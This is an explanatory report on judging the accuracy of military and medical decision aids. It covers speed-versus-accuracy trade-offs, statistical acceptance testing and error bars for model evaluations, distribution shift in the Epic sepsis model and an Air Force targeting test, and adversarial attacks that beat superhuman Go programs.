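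The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support. The summary alone made no clear difference. But in about half of all decisions, participants chose an initial answer before hearing the physical examination results. In 134 of the 408 decisions for which the aid had a recommendation, they answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared. When a correct recommendation appeared after a wrong answer, participants switched to the right answer 15 times and kept the wrong one 51 times.

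The recommendations may not explain the whole improvement. Without support, participants were right about 55% of the time. In the cases with recommendations, they were right 64% of the time when they settled on an answer before the recommendation appeared, and 68% when they settled on one afterward. Until the recommendation appeared, the display was the same as in the cases with only a summary, so chance or the mix of cases may account for part of the difference.

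The simulated aid needed no computing time, so it would have met any limit on machine latency, but its recommendation came after people had already decided. An earlier recommendation might have reached them in time, but it would have been based on less information and would probably have been wrong more often. To set a useful limit, a hospital could measure how long after a patient arrives its doctors decide.

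### Thinking longer against answering sooner

AI models also trade speed against accuracy. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. More steps often improve the answer, but each one takes time. Most tests don't count this time, so their results don't show the tradeoff.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, scored AI systems from 0 to 1 on three video games that kept running while the systems reasoned. A system that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the games sped up. One that answered within each turn kept pace, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. A combined system, in which a fast model could read a slow model's unfinished reasoning, scored 0.58 at the highest speed and 0.50 at the greatest difficulty.

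Pausing a test while each model answers can even reverse the models' ranking. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per answer, with Jev, a model designed for quick choices that took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when the games paused for each answer. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) also reports that rankings changed when language models had to compete in real time. A buyer who compares aids on stored cases without a time limit could therefore choose the wrong one.

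Speed helps only if enough accuracy survives. Lin and Wang ran two OpenAI models, Luna and Terra, with a little reasoning and with none:

| Model | Correct if time is ignored | Typical response time | Share of time with a correct decision in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, low reasoning | 99.9% | 2.4 s | 49.5% |
| Terra, low reasoning | 95.8% | 2.1 s | 52.1% |
| Terra, no reasoning | 81.9% | 1.4 s | 55.5% |
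| Luna, low reasoning | 89.9% | 2.4 s | 45.5% |
| Luna, no reasoning | 43.5% | 1.3 s | 30.9% |
| Jev | 62.4% | 0.2 s | 58.5% |

Without reasoning, Terra lost 14 points of accuracy but gained enough speed to get a better result. Luna lost 46 points and did much worse. Jev was wrong more than a third of the time but still had the best result in the table, mainly because of its lead when the situation changed fastest.

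Pairing models can do better. In Lin and Wang's best combination, a fast model answered first and Astra corrected it, which raised the share to 69.5%. But pairing can also reduce accuracy if the slower model's late answers can overwrite newer ones. When updates came every second, Jev alone was right 56.7% of the time, and adding a slower model in this way cut that to 49.4%.

The best balance also depends on the task. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, tested models of several sizes in simulated share trading and in the fighting game Street Fighter. In trading, the largest model earned the most when compressed slightly, which cut its response time from 801 to 713 milliseconds and raised its daily return from 23% to 27%. Further compression cut the response time to 623 milliseconds but lowered the return to 13%. A smaller model that answered in 394 milliseconds lost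 money. The trading results come from two shares on a single day, so the exact returns mean little.

In Street Fighter, a much smaller model won, with a response time of 195 milliseconds. The game can process only about five actions a second, so answering in less than 200 milliseconds brought no benefit. Similarly, a ship gains little from an aid that answers faster than its crew can use the answers.

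*Program Distillation* (2026) argues that the trade-off between speed and accuracy is not fundamental, because a large model's skill can be turned into a small program that decides faster and better. Wen and colleagues tried something similar by having a model write code to play their three games. The code helped in the game with a simple solution, but in the other two the model did better by choosing moves directly.

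Training can also reduce the loss. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) trained a small model in games that kept running, fed it new observations while it reasoned, and gradually increased the speed. At the highest speed, the model lost 18% of its score on familiar tasks, while a model trained in paused games lost at least 97%. Pan and colleagues had the slow GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev, which raised Jev's average from 13.5 to 24.2 without slowing it down.

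These results from games and simulations show that developers can make the tradeoff between speed and accuracy less severe. A buyer choosing among finished products still has to trade one for the other. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) recommends reporting losses from delay separately from losses from poor decisions, with both measured on the equipment that will be used. The buyer can then see whether an aid needs a faster computer or a better model.

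### Choosing among three aids

Suppose the navy can buy an aid that is 90% accurate and answers in two seconds, one that is 95% accurate and takes five, or one that is 97% accurate and takes 20. Nobody knows in advance how long a chance to act will last, but each passing second is equally likely to end it. The probability that the chance survives to time *t* is then:

P(chance survives to t) = exp(−t/T)

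Here *T* is the average time for which a chance lasts. Multiplying this probability by an aid's accuracy gives the share of cases in which its answer is both right and in time:

| Aid | If T is 28 seconds | If T is 200 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate in 2 seconds | 84% | 89% |
| 95% accurate in 5 seconds | 79% | 93% |
| 97% accurate in 20 seconds | 47% | 88% |

The fastest aid is best when the average time a chance lasts, *T*, is 28 seconds, and the middle aid is best when *T* is 200 seconds. These two aids are equally good when *T* is about 55 seconds, and the slowest is best only when *T* exceeds 12 minutes. When *T* is 28 seconds, even a perfect aid that took five seconds would do very slightly worse than the aid that takes two seconds and is 90% accurate.

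A known deadline leads to a different choice. In the missile example, the aid has 13 seconds to respond, and responding sooner brings no benefit. The two-second and five-second aids are both fast enough, so the navy should choose the more accurate one. The 20-second aid is too slow to be useful. The 28 seconds here is a fixed limit for the aid and the officer together, whereas in the other calculation it is an average.

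The table also assumes that a wrong answer does no more harm than a late one. If acting on a wrong recommendation does as much harm as acting on a right one does good, each wrong answer cancels out a right one. At a *T* of 28 seconds, the middle aid is then slightly better than the fastest, with a net benefit of 75% of the maximum compared with 74%.

The same formula gives the effect of ARI's minimum. If an extra five-second pause is the only delay, the officer loses 16% of chances when *T* is 28 seconds and 2.5% when *T* is 200 seconds. Suppose the officer would make the right decision 80% of the time without the pause. To keep the number of correct, timely decisions from falling, the pause would have to raise that share to about 96% in the first case, but only to 82% in the second.

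## Testing whether the accuracy target has been met

The three aids in the last example had stated accuracies of 90%, 95% and 97%, which the navy would want to check before buying one. An aid's true accuracy is the share of its outputs that would be correct over an unlimited number of similar cases. The navy can only estimate this by counting correct outputs in a sample, and chance moves that count up or down.

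### What 100 cases can show

Suppose testers draw 100 tracks at random and the aid gets 95 right. If *p* is the share correct, *n* the number of cases and *z* is 1.96, a good formula for the 95% confidence interval is Wilson's:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The resulting interval is about 89% to 98%, so the aid's true error rate could plausibly be as low as 2% or as high as 11%. Adding cases narrows the interval slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The navy would need roughly 1,800 tracks to measure an accuracy of about 95% to within one percentage point either way.

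A pass mark of 95 correct out of 100 test cases would let through some aids that miss a 95% accuracy target and reject many that meet it. An aid whose true accuracy is 90% makes ten errors per 100 cases on average, but it makes five or fewer, and so passes, in about 6% of such tests. If 17 suppliers each offered such an aid, one would pass on average. An aid whose true accuracy is 95% would fail 38% of the time.

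### Allowing few errors or none

To guard against accepting a poor aid, the navy can ask how likely one would be to pass by luck. An aid that is exactly 95% accurate gets *n* independent cases right in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. For this to be no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

Getting 59 answers right in a row supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that an aid is at least 95% accurate. An aid below that accuracy would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. At the same confidence, a buyer would need 29 correct answers in a row for a 90% target and 299 for a 99% target. Keeping the 95% target but raising the confidence to 99% would require 90.

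If the navy allows one error, it needs 93 cases, because the chance that an aid with exactly 95% accuracy makes no errors or one is then just under 5%:

0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² ≈ 0.04998

These tests protect the buyer at the supplier's expense. An aid that exactly meets the target fails 95% of the time, so the supplier has to build something considerably better:

| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if truly 95% accurate | If 98% accurate | If 99% accurate |
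|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5% | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 5% | 44% | 76% |
| 10 | 336 | 5% | 92% | 99.9% |

An aid would have to be 99.8% accurate to have a 90% chance of passing the shortest test. An aid that is 95% accurate is equally likely to pass the shortest test and the longest test in the table, but one that is 98% accurate is far less likely to fail the longest. A supplier with a good product therefore has reason to help pay for more test cases.

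The navy must choose the number of cases and the number of permitted errors before testing begins. Suppose testers run 59 cases, find one error, and then decide to extend the test to 93 cases and allow that error. An aid that is exactly 95% accurate can now pass with either no errors in 59 cases or one in 93, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

### Counting only the dangerous cases

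For a sensitivity target, *n* is the number of hostile aircraft in the test. A random sample of 1,000 tracks from the ship would contain about ten. If the aid caught all ten, the navy could say with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity was at least 74%. The 990 harmless tracks would help measure the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. At a base rate of 1%, testers would have to label about 5,900 random tracks to find 59 hostile ones.

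Testers usually avoid this by deliberately collecting dangerous cases. The published percentages from Aidoc's embolism study imply that the software caught 202 of the 214 scans that showed an embolism. That was more than enough for the 80% target but not enough to demonstrate 95% sensitivity.

Any slice that matters needs its own quota too, since a high overall score guarantees little about a small slice. Testers usually fill quotas by stratified sampling, in which they fix the proportions of chosen properties in the test set. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that doing this for several properties requires either a very large dataset or a compromise that gets the proportion of each property right but not the proportions of their combinations. A test set for the ship could have the right share of helicopters and of heavy rain but hardly any helicopters in heavy rain.

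### Failures too rare to test for

The ship's risk budget gave a sensitivity target of 99.98% if the crew had come to depend on the aid. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target, the aid would have to correctly identify about 15,000 hostile aircraft in a row. At 100 aircraft a month, this would take twelve and a half years.

Requirements in aviation are far stricter. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), a NASA paper, consider software that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. If *q* is the probability of failure per input and the software receives *K* inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is:

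P(failure) = 1 − (1 − q)^(K × t)

At ten inputs a second, *q* must be below about 3 in 10¹⁵. Testers running one copy of such software could expect to wait more than a million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they could expect to wait 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also reject two popular shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In the data they used, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as its developers removed six bugs. On that trend, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and combine the versions' outputs by vote. The reliability calculated for this method is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming independence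 at such low failure rates would take as much testing as checking directly whether a program meets the requirement.

Butler and Finelli do allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If software handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to expect a failure at the one-in-a-billion level. Decision aids are somewhat similar, because a computer can replay years of stored tracks in an afternoon. But they note that someone must also check whether each answer was right. For the ship's aid, testing is limited by the small number of hostile aircraft with a known identity, which faster computers can't increase.

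Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If someone starts with no view about a system's failure rate and learns only that it has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another *t* hours is only about one half. A year without an accident is therefore weak evidence that the next ten years will be free of accidents.

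Safety engineers also use evidence other than testing, such as records of how developers built and reviewed the software, mathematical proofs that code matches its specification, and experience with similar systems. Proof is of limited use for a trained aid, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a hostile aircraft looks like on radar. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining sources of evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims as strong as one in a billion.

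Airliners with computerised controls have turned out to be extremely safe. A long safety record can justify confidence in a system, but a buyer has to decide before that record exists. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) agrees that scheduled air transport is remarkably safe, but recalls that Littlewood was already asking in the 1980s how Airbus had turned a one-in-a-billion requirement into a claimed fact. Strigini has found that writing out the argument for a claim formally often shows the claim to be outlandish. It also shows what evidence is missing, and with that evidence a more modest claim might be provable. For the ship, a modest claim might be that the aid catches at least 95% of hostile aircraft of listed types, with a separate test of how many of the rest the crew catches.

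### Test cases that resemble one another

All these calculations assume that cases are independent. Real test sets often contain groups of similar cases, such as many tracks from one exercise or many questions about one document. If the aid misjudges the first track in an exercise, it will probably misjudge others, so each additional track provides less information than an independent case would.

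Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each group has *m* cases and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose a supplier tests an aid on 1,000 items, with 20 variants of each of 50 scenarios, and results on variants of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 items are worth about 208 independent ones. If the aid gets 950 right, the supplier might report a confidence interval of 93.5% to 96.2%, but the interval is about 91% to 97% once the correlation is taken into account. Adding more variants would hardly help, because 50 scenarios at this correlation can never be worth more than 250 independent items. Spreading 1,000 items over 500 scenarios instead would make them worth 833.

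Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing the names and numbers. A language model's score on 100 problems, each from a different template, typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to the next. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it typically varied by 9.2 points. The 95% intervals calculated as if the problems were independent were about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates only 51% of them contained the true score.

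The correlation in that experiment was very high, at 0.74. For software repair tasks drawn from the same code repository, Qiu found a typical value below 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only as much information as about 26 chosen at random. A buyer therefore needs an estimate of the correlation for the relevant kind of case. Qiu recommends taking it from earlier results on other cases or systems, because a test that covers only a few scenarios gives almost no information about how much scenarios differ. Widening the intervals using such an estimate restored their coverage to between 93% and 98% for ordinary accuracy.

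### Error bars for language models

Developers of language models long published test scores without error bars, which show statistical uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, recommends reporting every score with its standard error (the typical distance between a score and the true value), the number of questions, and the number of groups of related questions. On one reading test with several questions per passage, accounting for these groups tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

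Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question when both have answered the same questions. Suppose two aids judge the same 1,000 tracks, and one gets 950 right and the other 935. If the navy treats these as separate tests, the difference is 1.5 points with an interval from −0.5 to 3.5, so the aids might be equally good. But if it compares the aids track by track and finds that their results differed on only 25 tracks, with the first aid right on 20 of those, the interval narrows to between 0.5 and 2.5 points. The navy then has fair evidence that the first aid is better.

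Miller calculates error bars with the textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object that this formula relies on the central limit theorem, a result about averages of many independent observations, while specialised tests often have fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers every question correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the model's true accuracy is exactly 100%. For 20 correct answers out of 20, Wilson's formula instead gives an interval of 84% to 100%.

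The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since their methods give similar intervals on large tests. On small tests, there is a strong case for Wilson's formula, or for the Bayesian intervals that Bowyer and colleagues also recommend, because both are almost as easy to calculate as the textbook interval. For 95 correct out of 100, the textbook interval is 91% to 99%. Its lower end, which is the one a buyer should care about, is two points higher than Wilson's. For tests that are both small and grouped, Bowyer and colleagues found that even Miller's adjustment left intervals too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups worked at every size they tried.

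The width of an error bar also depends on what the score is meant to measure. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance, summarised in its *New Report*, that separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions, so a clear difference between two models on the fixed set can become unclear for the population. The navy needs generalised accuracy because the tracks it encounters in operation will not be the ones it used in testing.

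### Running the same case again

Many language models generate text partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing model tests, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

Testers can reduce this noise by running each case several times and averaging the results. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two runs per question cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions. A supplier who runs 100 tracks ten times still has only 100 cases, and counting them as 1,000 will make the error bars too narrow. Miller also warns against turning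 down the model's randomness just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour under test.

Repeated runs also help show whether errors are confined to certain tracks or could occur on any track, which average accuracy can't show. Suppose one aid is always right on 95% of tracks and always wrong on the other 5%, while another has a 95% chance of being right on every track, each time it runs. Both are 95% accurate on a single try. If the navy runs each track four times and counts only tracks with four correct answers, the first aid still scores 95% and the second scores about 81%.

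The second aid is not necessarily worse. Its errors differ between runs, so a majority vote among three runs would remove most of them, if the time budget allows for three. Repeating runs would not reveal the first aid's errors, but testers who find them can tell the crew which tracks to watch. Real models show both patterns. According to NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each argument question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another.

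*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of how consistently models answer 544 prompts that are easy for people. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions, and the strictest measure requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated tries and across the family.

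The five best of the 18 models, all released by leading companies, were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, they averaged 86%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. They reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they could generally do the tasks but did not do them every time. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points. Questions about images accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

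Some drop is to be expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The scores also do not estimate how often these models fail on everyday easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, which makes the test harder than a random selection would be. The results will also date quickly, because *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google's announcement (Kelly, 2026), reports significant progress over the previous six months. Still, a buyer whose supplier claims 97% accuracy should ask whether the figure comes from one run per case, and what share of cases the system gets right every time.

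### Leaked answers and tuning to the test

A model trained on the test questions can score well by reproducing memorised answers. Language models are trained on much of the public internet, so any published test may end up in the training data of later models. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues wrote new starting prompts and released only about a fifth of the test. NIST (2026) has launched a programme that lets developers submit models for testing on unseen data in an environment that NIST controls.

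Suppliers can also fit a product to a test without seeing the answers, by trying often enough. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of an aid, each truly 90% accurate, scores them all on the same 100 tracks and submits the best. If the versions' errors are independent, the chance that at least one scores 95 or more is about 69%, compared with 6% for a single version. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because developers normally choose the version with the highest score. The navy can protect itself by keeping its acceptance cases secret, having the supplier name one version before the test, and drawing new cases each time a failed aid is resubmitted. New cases alone are not enough if attempts are unlimited. An aid that is exactly 95% accurate passes the 59-case test only 5% of the time, but it has an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

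## Accuracy when conditions change or an opponent adapts

If an aid passes an acceptance test on secret cases at the first attempt, the navy has a good estimate of its accuracy on tracks like those in the test. Pfaff describes the usual military standard of trust in similar terms, saying that a system must give accurate, robust and repeated results under its "expected conditions of use". The estimate may no longer hold if conditions change, for example because the ship sails to a busier sea, receives a new radar or goes to war. A difference between the cases in a test and the cases a system handles in use is called distribution shift.

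### Why a good test result may not last

Let *x* stand for the evidence about an aircraft, such as its speed, height and radio signals, and *y* for the truth, hostile or harmless. Accuracy depends on how often each combination of evidence and truth occurs, and there are two ways to break this down:

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The simplest change is in P(y), the base rate. Hostile aircraft look the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them. The aid that misses half the hostile aircraft is 95% accurate when the base rate is 1%. If a war raises the base rate to 30%, the aid's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but its accuracy falls to 82% because there are many more hostile aircraft and it still misses half of them. Its predictive value rises from 10% to more than 80%. A buyer can calculate both figures in advance for any base rate, so this is the easiest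 kind of shift to prepare for.

The mix of cases can also change, so that P(x) shifts while the same evidence still points to the same truth. Suppose an aid is 97% accurate in clear weather and 77% accurate in heavy rain. If 10% of the test tracks were in heavy rain, its overall accuracy was 95%. In a monsoon, with half the tracks in heavy rain, it would be 87%. This calculation works only for conditions that the test included. If an opponent starts flying a new type of drone, the navy has no test result for that drone to include in the average.

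The problem is harder when P(y | x) changes, so that the same evidence means something else. In peacetime, an aircraft that approaches the ship without a transponder signal is unusual and suspicious. If airlines then start switching off their transponders near a war zone, most aircraft without a signal will be airliners. A model trained on the old tracks will still treat a missing signal as suspicious, however many tracks it was trained on, so the navy has to collect and label new ones.

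Using an aid can change the cases used to measure its accuracy. Suppose the crew radios every aircraft that the aid flags, and many of them turn away. Investigators may never learn what those pilots intended. If investigators record all these aircraft as harmless, they count any warning that turned away a hostile aircraft as a false alarm. If they record the aircraft as hostile because the aid flagged them, they count every one of those flags as correct.

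The aid may change too. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that testing once before deployment is no longer enough for generative models, because they change constantly and do many tasks. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. In 30 days the ship meets about 100 hostile aircraft, just enough to demonstrate 95% sensitivity if the new model misses at most one. Someone would still have to establish what each aircraft was.

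### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

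The model's AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported (0.5 is no better than guessing). At the cut-off studied, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%, yet missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Those counts imply a sensitivity of 33% and a predictive value of 12%. Its accuracy was about 80%, whereas a program that never raised an alert would have been 93% accurate. Only 183 of the patients it identified had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, which means few of its alerts could have drawn doctors' attention to sepsis they had not already acted on.

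The change of hospital probably explains only part of the gap between Epic's results and the University of Michigan's. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition with a different time of onset, so the two results used different reference standards as well as different patients.

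The choice of inputs may also have contributed. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the original model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the prescription can look accurate but come too late to help.

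In a separate study, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, Michigan Medicine reports. Across all the outside evaluations that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites, the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so a hospital that relied on one of these figures could have badly misjudged how well the model worked on its own patients.

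Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the original used the same coefficients everywhere, while the new one trains on each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly what Epic had reported, and it outperformed the original at every site. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still used the original.

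Even after local training, the model's alert cut-offs differed between sites. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and between 29 and 37 at the other three sites, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could get a very different sensitivity. At the cut-offs that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct.

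The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases there.

The study also shows how using a model can distort measurements of its accuracy. Patients counted as having sepsis only if their organs were failing and doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a culture, which is a laboratory test for infection. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They doubt the effect was large, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and all four sites had already been using alerts from the original model.

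### The Air Force targeting test

A US Air Force experiment is a well-known military example of distribution shift. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described it in 2021 to the news site Defense One, which reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. In Simpson's account, the 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers. He gave no figure for the accuracy that anyone had expected or measured beforehand, though people often retell the story as a fall from an expected accuracy of 90% to an actual 25%.

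The experimental target-recognition program performed well in perfect conditions, with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. With data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above, it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Simpson, who blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

The article does not give the number of images or define accuracy, so the 25% could be the share of missiles found or the share of detections that were right. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so readers cannot tell from the account which of them lowered the accuracy. Testing all eight combinations of the old and new conditions would have been more informative. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson described a test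 with a second set of sensor data and did not mention operational use.

The confidence figure is more worrying, as Simpson himself said. A common safeguard is to refer a case to a person when the program's confidence is low. If the program gave most of its answers a confidence of about 90%, a rule that referred everything below 80% would have let most of the mistakes through. A model's calibration depends on the mix of cases, and it can fail at the same time as accuracy.

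Defense One also quotes Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, who calls algorithms "brittle" when they fail outside a narrow set of assumptions. Developers usually address this by collecting more varied training data. Carmakers can photograph pedestrians from any angle, but armed forces have few pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles, and most of those may be from overhead. Developers therefore generate artificial images from the real ones. These can fill some gaps, but testing on them cannot show how well the program works on real missiles from angles nobody has photographed.

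### When an opponent picks the cases

Rain and new radars do not seek out an aid's weaknesses. An accuracy figure is an average over cases that arrive without regard to those weaknesses, and an opponent can choose the cases instead. Let *a* be the aid's normal accuracy, *s* its accuracy in some weak slice, and *q* the share of cases that the opponent steers into that slice. If the remaining cases are as before, the new accuracy is:

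a' = (1 − q) × a + q × s

With *a* at 95%, *s* at 10% and *q* at 30%, accuracy falls to 69.5%:

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.695

An aid can have a slice this weak and still be 95% accurate overall, provided that the slice is small.

An opponent of the ship controls its own aircraft but not the airliners, so applying the formula to sensitivity usually makes more sense. Suppose the aid normally catches 95 of the 100 hostile aircraft a month, but only 10% of those that fly a particular approach. If the opponent sends 30 aircraft that way, sensitivity falls to 69.5% and the number of misses rises from five to about 30. Hostile aircraft are still 1% of the tracks, so overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 94.7%, and an officer who watched that figure alone would hardly notice that the opponent had found a weakness.

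The opponent can also lower overall accuracy by sending large numbers of cheap decoys. If harmless drones made up 30% of all tracks and the aid flagged 90% of those drones, the crew would get 2,700 extra false alarms a month.

The formula can also help decide which improvements to fund. Raising normal accuracy from 95% to 99% would lift the result under attack from 69.5% to 72.3%. Raising accuracy in the weak slice from 10% to 50% would instead lift it from 69.5% to 81.5%, though it might barely change the score on an ordinary test. As *q* approaches 100%, the effect of normal accuracy on the result under attack falls to zero.

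All this assumes that the opponent can find a weak slice. An excellent system might have none, or its weak slices might be too obscure for anyone to find in time.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go is a good test of how AI holds up against an adapting opponent, because the best programs play far better than any person and have trained against opponents that try to beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They trained a second program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program could look up how the copy would evaluate any position, but could not see its internal workings.

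The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It had learned to steer games into a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudges and that rarely comes up in normal play. The attacker was otherwise weak enough that human amateurs beat it easily, although KataGo beats professionals.

More search time helped KataGo only partly. When it examined ten million positions before each move, far more than it needs to outplay any person, the attacker still won 72% of games. KataGo also had more than one weakness. The researchers' first attacker had exploited a different mistake, and after they patched KataGo against it, they trained a new attacker that exploited the second weakness.

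Several groups have since tried to fix the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack to its training. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve, and they also built a program with a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers or retrained old ones:

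| Defence | Games won by attackers already known | Games won by a new or retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack in training | None, for the original attacker | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% |
| A different type of network | 2.5%, for the original attacker | 78% |

The programs searched to different depths in these games, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Each defence worked well against known attackers but poorly against a new one. The new attackers also took little computing to produce, and the one in the second row took less than 5% of the computing that went into the defence. Deeper search by the defender stopped that attacker almost completely, but another attacker still won 42% of games when the defender searched 16 times as deeply as that.

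A supplier who reports that an aid resists all known attacks is therefore reporting the middle column. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. They combined two types of network and cut the original attacker's success rate from 70% to 24%, starting from positions in which the trap was already in place. The program does handle such positions better, but they did not train a new attacker against it. KataGo moved to networks of a related type between July and September 2026. Its developers report that these are stronger and more efficient, but that claim concerns ordinary play.

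Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources compared with discovering it, so a program that trained on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually become secure. They suggest faster methods of finding attacks, and defences that keep learning while the program is in use.

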